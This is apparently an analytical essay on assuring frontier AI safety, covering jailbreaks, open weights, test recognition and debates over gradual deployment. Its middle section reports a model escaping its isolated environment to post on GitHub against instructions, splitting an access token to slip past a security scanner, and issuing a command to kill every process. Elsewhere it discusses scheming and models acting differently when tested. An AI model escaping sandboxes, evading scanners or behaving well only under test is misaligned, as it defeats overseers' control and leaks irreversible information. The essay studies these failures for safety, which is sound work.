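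### Misuse by skilled attackers

Attackers look for failures that ordinary users never encounter. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The safeguards therefore had many gaps, but we can't tell from the total how often an attack succeeds.

Safeguards have improved. According to the UK government, its AI Security Institute once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours, about 40 times as long, for a later generation of models. The testers still found some way past every system they tried. Several hours of expert work will stop most casual users, but not a criminal group, which can keep reusing the method once it has found it.

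Attackers also have strong reasons to hide their successes. Engineers of self-driving cars often get a warning from a near miss before anyone is hurt, while the first sign of a jailbreak may be the attack itself. The developer can then close the attacker's account, but it cannot take back what the attacker has learned or stolen. Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of secret information as an example of irrecoverable harm.

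The developer has more control over who uses the model. It can reserve the most dangerous abilities for approved organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos, and watch for suspicious requests.

A developer loses that control if it publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can keep a copy, run it unmonitored and train it further. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* advises developers to consider how a malicious party could modify a model before they share its weights. Removing dangerous knowledge before release only partly helps. Ziosi and colleagues report that existing methods suppress such knowledge in most situations, but that attackers can easily restore it with clever prompts or further training. A developer can still publish weaker models first, but it cannot roll back any of them.

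Comparison is also difficult. The useful measure is "uplift", meaning how much more harm a person can do with the model than with a search engine or an older model. Researchers can estimate uplift on practice tasks, but they cannot compare rates of real catastrophes because there have been too few.

### Models acting against their developers' intentions

#### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The leading closed models did well above chance. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, which means that, given one transcript of each kind, they would rate the test as more test-like about four times in five.

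This measures an ability that a model may have without using it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore separates what models recognise when asked from what they mention unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that in one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested, unprompted, in about 9% of transcripts.

The true share could be much higher, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out. In most of the report's safety tests, the Beam model mentioned being tested about as often as in real use. The exception was a jailbreak test, so recognition may distort the results of misuse tests too.

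There is also some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research cut models' rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1% by training them not to scheme. But the training also made the models more aware of their situation, so *The Evaluation Differential* suggests that part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests. This fits a finding cited in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that a model's covert actions could increase when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested.

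Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. Testers would measure a rate of 10% if it recognised no tests, but only 1% if it learned to recognise 90% of them, even though its behaviour in real use had not changed. Nobody has shown that this happened in OpenAI's experiment, but testers could not distinguish it from a real improvement by the test result alone.

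More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. Many of the worst dangers arise in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. Being put in charge of a power grid, for example, is strong evidence that a model is being tested. The UK case study concludes that, for this reason, it may be impossible to keep models from recognizing some tests.

#### Failures during internal use

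The failures developers have found so far have mostly been visible and fairly small. OpenAI describes one from an internal evaluation in which its model for long tasks competed in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in the isolated environment meant to block outside access and posted the results on GitHub.

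OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. Although the leak did little harm, it was irreversible because the contestants now knew the method.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a code that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together later, so that the scanner never received the whole token. The model described all this in its reasoning and its comments to the user, which made the failure easy to understand. Engineers might not have that advantage with future models. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

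OpenAI then improved its safeguards and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on the machine. It did no damage because it timed out before it ran, but it looks more serious when judged by what it could have done.

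Internal use also weakens the protection a staged release can give, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Developers often use their most capable systems themselves first, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know much less about how companies decide to use a system internally than about public releases.

#### No history to learn from

Ziosi and colleagues also note that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control. A developer can compare a new model with its predecessor, but the older model may have been safe only because it was less capable. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, warn that past data are an unreliable guide to future risk when a system and its environment keep changing. They were writing about automated driving, where makers at least want the next version to do the same job, whereas frontier developers want each model to do things the last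 one could not.

### Illustration: three billion clean conversations

Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its chatbot causes a catastrophe in no more than one conversation in a billion. (The numbers here are invented.) By the 3/n rule, the developer needs 3 billion conversations without a catastrophe. Aircraft makers cannot log 3 billion test hours, but a chatbot with 500 million conversations a day would reach 3 billion in six days.

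But that target is far too weak, because the heavy use that produces evidence quickly also gives a rare failure more chances to happen. At one catastrophe per billion conversations, this chatbot would cause one every two days. To keep the chance of even one catastrophe in ten years to about 5%, the rate could be no higher than one in 36.5 trillion. To show the rate was that low, the developer would need about 110 trillion conversations without a catastrophe, which would take 600 years.

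Those conversations would also put real people at risk. If the developer instead ran a million automated tests a day, it would need more than eight years to reach even the first 3 billion, and would have replaced the model long before then.

The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every failure. If it notices only a share d of them, the bound rises from 3/n to

3 ÷ (n × d)

If the developer notices only one in 100 failures (d = 0.01), 3 billion conversations with no recorded failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 10 million. If the model hides its failures, d may be close to zero, and the developer cannot measure d by counting the failures it noticed. The 3 billion conversations then put no useful limit on the failure rate.

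The calculation does not hold for failures that someone triggers deliberately, even if the developer would notice them. Suppose a particular wording makes the model help with an attack, and that wording would come up by chance once in a trillion conversations. There is a 99.7% chance that 3 billion ordinary conversations will not include it. But an attacker who finds the wording can use it in every conversation, and the model will then fail close to 100% of the time.

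The same problem arises if a model misbehaves only in a situation it has not yet met, such as having unmonitored access to the servers it runs on. Testing it in additional ordinary conversations would not reveal the misbehavior, so testers have to search for the trigger or make sure the model can do little damage when somebody finds it.

### Should developers learn by deploying?

#### The case for gradual deployment

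OpenAI has defended learning from deployment for years. It gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that doing so had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most.

*How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI improves steadily, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI's experience with its model for long tasks supports this, because the company found the failures while only a limited group of staff had access. OpenAI also accepts that the risks may one day outweigh the benefits. It might then test models only in controlled settings, limit them to trusted users, or release a model's outputs instead of the model itself.

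In a document on its safety and alignment philosophy, OpenAI attributes its early decision not to release GPT-2 to an older belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the document but accused the company of rewriting its history. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the document very good given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

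The assumption of steady progress matters most, and it is weaker than it looks, because harm can jump even if ability grows steadily. In the GitHub case, OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they hit the restrictions on their environment, while the new one kept trying for an hour and got out. Experience with the earlier models would have suggested that the restrictions worked.

#### The case from critical-systems engineering

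Bloomfield and Rushby would have developers ask two questions before they deploy a model: how much harm could it do before anyone realised deploying it was a mistake, and could they recover? The answers are usually reassuring for a flattering chatbot, but they may not be for a model that can break into well-protected systems.

They also think developers rely on the wrong evidence. Nobody understands in detail how a large model works, so developers have to test it from the outside, for example by red-teaming (having people attack it to find weaknesses). In their view, this gives "very low confidence", and more of the same testing would not raise confidence enough for a critical system, because high reliability needs different methods of design and assurance.

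They would rather put independent, well-verified guards around the model than rely on adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to leaving a fox to guard a henhouse. They also prefer arguments from design to arguments from probability. For example, pointing out that a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material is more convincing than calculating that an explosion is very unlikely. By the same logic, a model with no network connection is safer than one that has learned not to misuse its connection.

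A developer can reply that this kind of engineering begins with a known environment and a list of hazards, and that nobody can specify either for a model that people use for almost anything. OpenAI's point that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour also applies to lists of hazards, and deployment is one way to find more of them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the environment is usually unknown, and suggest studying a range of representative uses instead. Developers have added more isolation and monitoring since the two wrote in 2024, which answers part of their criticism.

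Developers still need a guard despite this reply. If they cannot list the hazards of a powerful model, they have good reason to start with uses where it can do little damage.

#### The case for stricter safety arguments

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, support safety cases but think AI researchers often misuse them. They object that in too many of these cases, the only argument is that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour before release and did not find it. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its hazards throughout development, and that not crashing in tests is only one part of the argument for its safety.

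They want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. If the hazard is that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer would first consider what to leave out of the training data. It would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards where refusals fail, and record who accepted the remaining risk.

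Others doubt that a better document would help. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that this criticism is fair for "paper safety", where a document merely approves a decision, but that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development.

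That is a good answer to Greenblatt, but it does not solve the problem of tests that a model can recognise. One of their own examples of reducing risk is the fall in scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Even a careful argument that uses this figure needs separate evidence that the models behave the same way outside the test.

#### The case for waiting

Some people conclude that developers should not build certain systems until someone can verify them. Burton and McDermid take a similar but narrower position on machines such as automated vehicles. They think that systems that can change their own goals should not perform safety-related tasks in open, changing environments, because engineers could not be sure the new goals were appropriate. They expect this limit to move as assurance methods improve. They also leave artificial general intelligence out of their method, since it would need much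 more research and public debate.

The argument for waiting is in one respect stronger for frontier AI, because a model can break into another company's systems while its developer is still testing it, whereas an unfinished car in a garage is harmless. If a failure could be hidden and irreversible, a rule that applies only at release may come too late. Conventional risk assessment also offers little help with the most extreme case, an existential catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues note that if there were even a negligible chance of one, its severity would appear to be infinite.

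One proposal for verifying such systems, "guaranteed safe" AI, combines a formal statement of what counts as safe, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that checks the system against both. Bloomfield and Rushby regard it as an exception to the weak methods they criticise, but they say it covers only three of the eight steps that engineers follow for critical systems. The missing steps include finding the hazards and checking that the safety requirements cover them, which is where the makers of the 737 MAX went wrong.

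Defenders of gradual deployment can reply that nobody knows when, or whether, such verification will be possible. Careful developers who waited for it would give up both the benefits of AI and the chance to learn from weaker models, while less careful ones carried on. OpenAI argues that governments should set safeguards now and strengthen them with experience, rather than wait for perfect ones.

The point about less careful developers is a serious objection to one company stopping alone, but it is not evidence that anyone's model is safe. An aircraft maker could not get an untested design approved by pointing out that a rival was about to fly one. The point about less careful developers is a better argument for an agreement that binds all developers, and OpenAI itself now calls for collective action to pace development.

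Learning from weaker models is the better reason not to wait, and it holds as long as their failures stay small and visible. A developer that relies on this reason should state in advance what would make it stop. One example would be a serious failure that its own monitoring missed and someone outside the company discovered.
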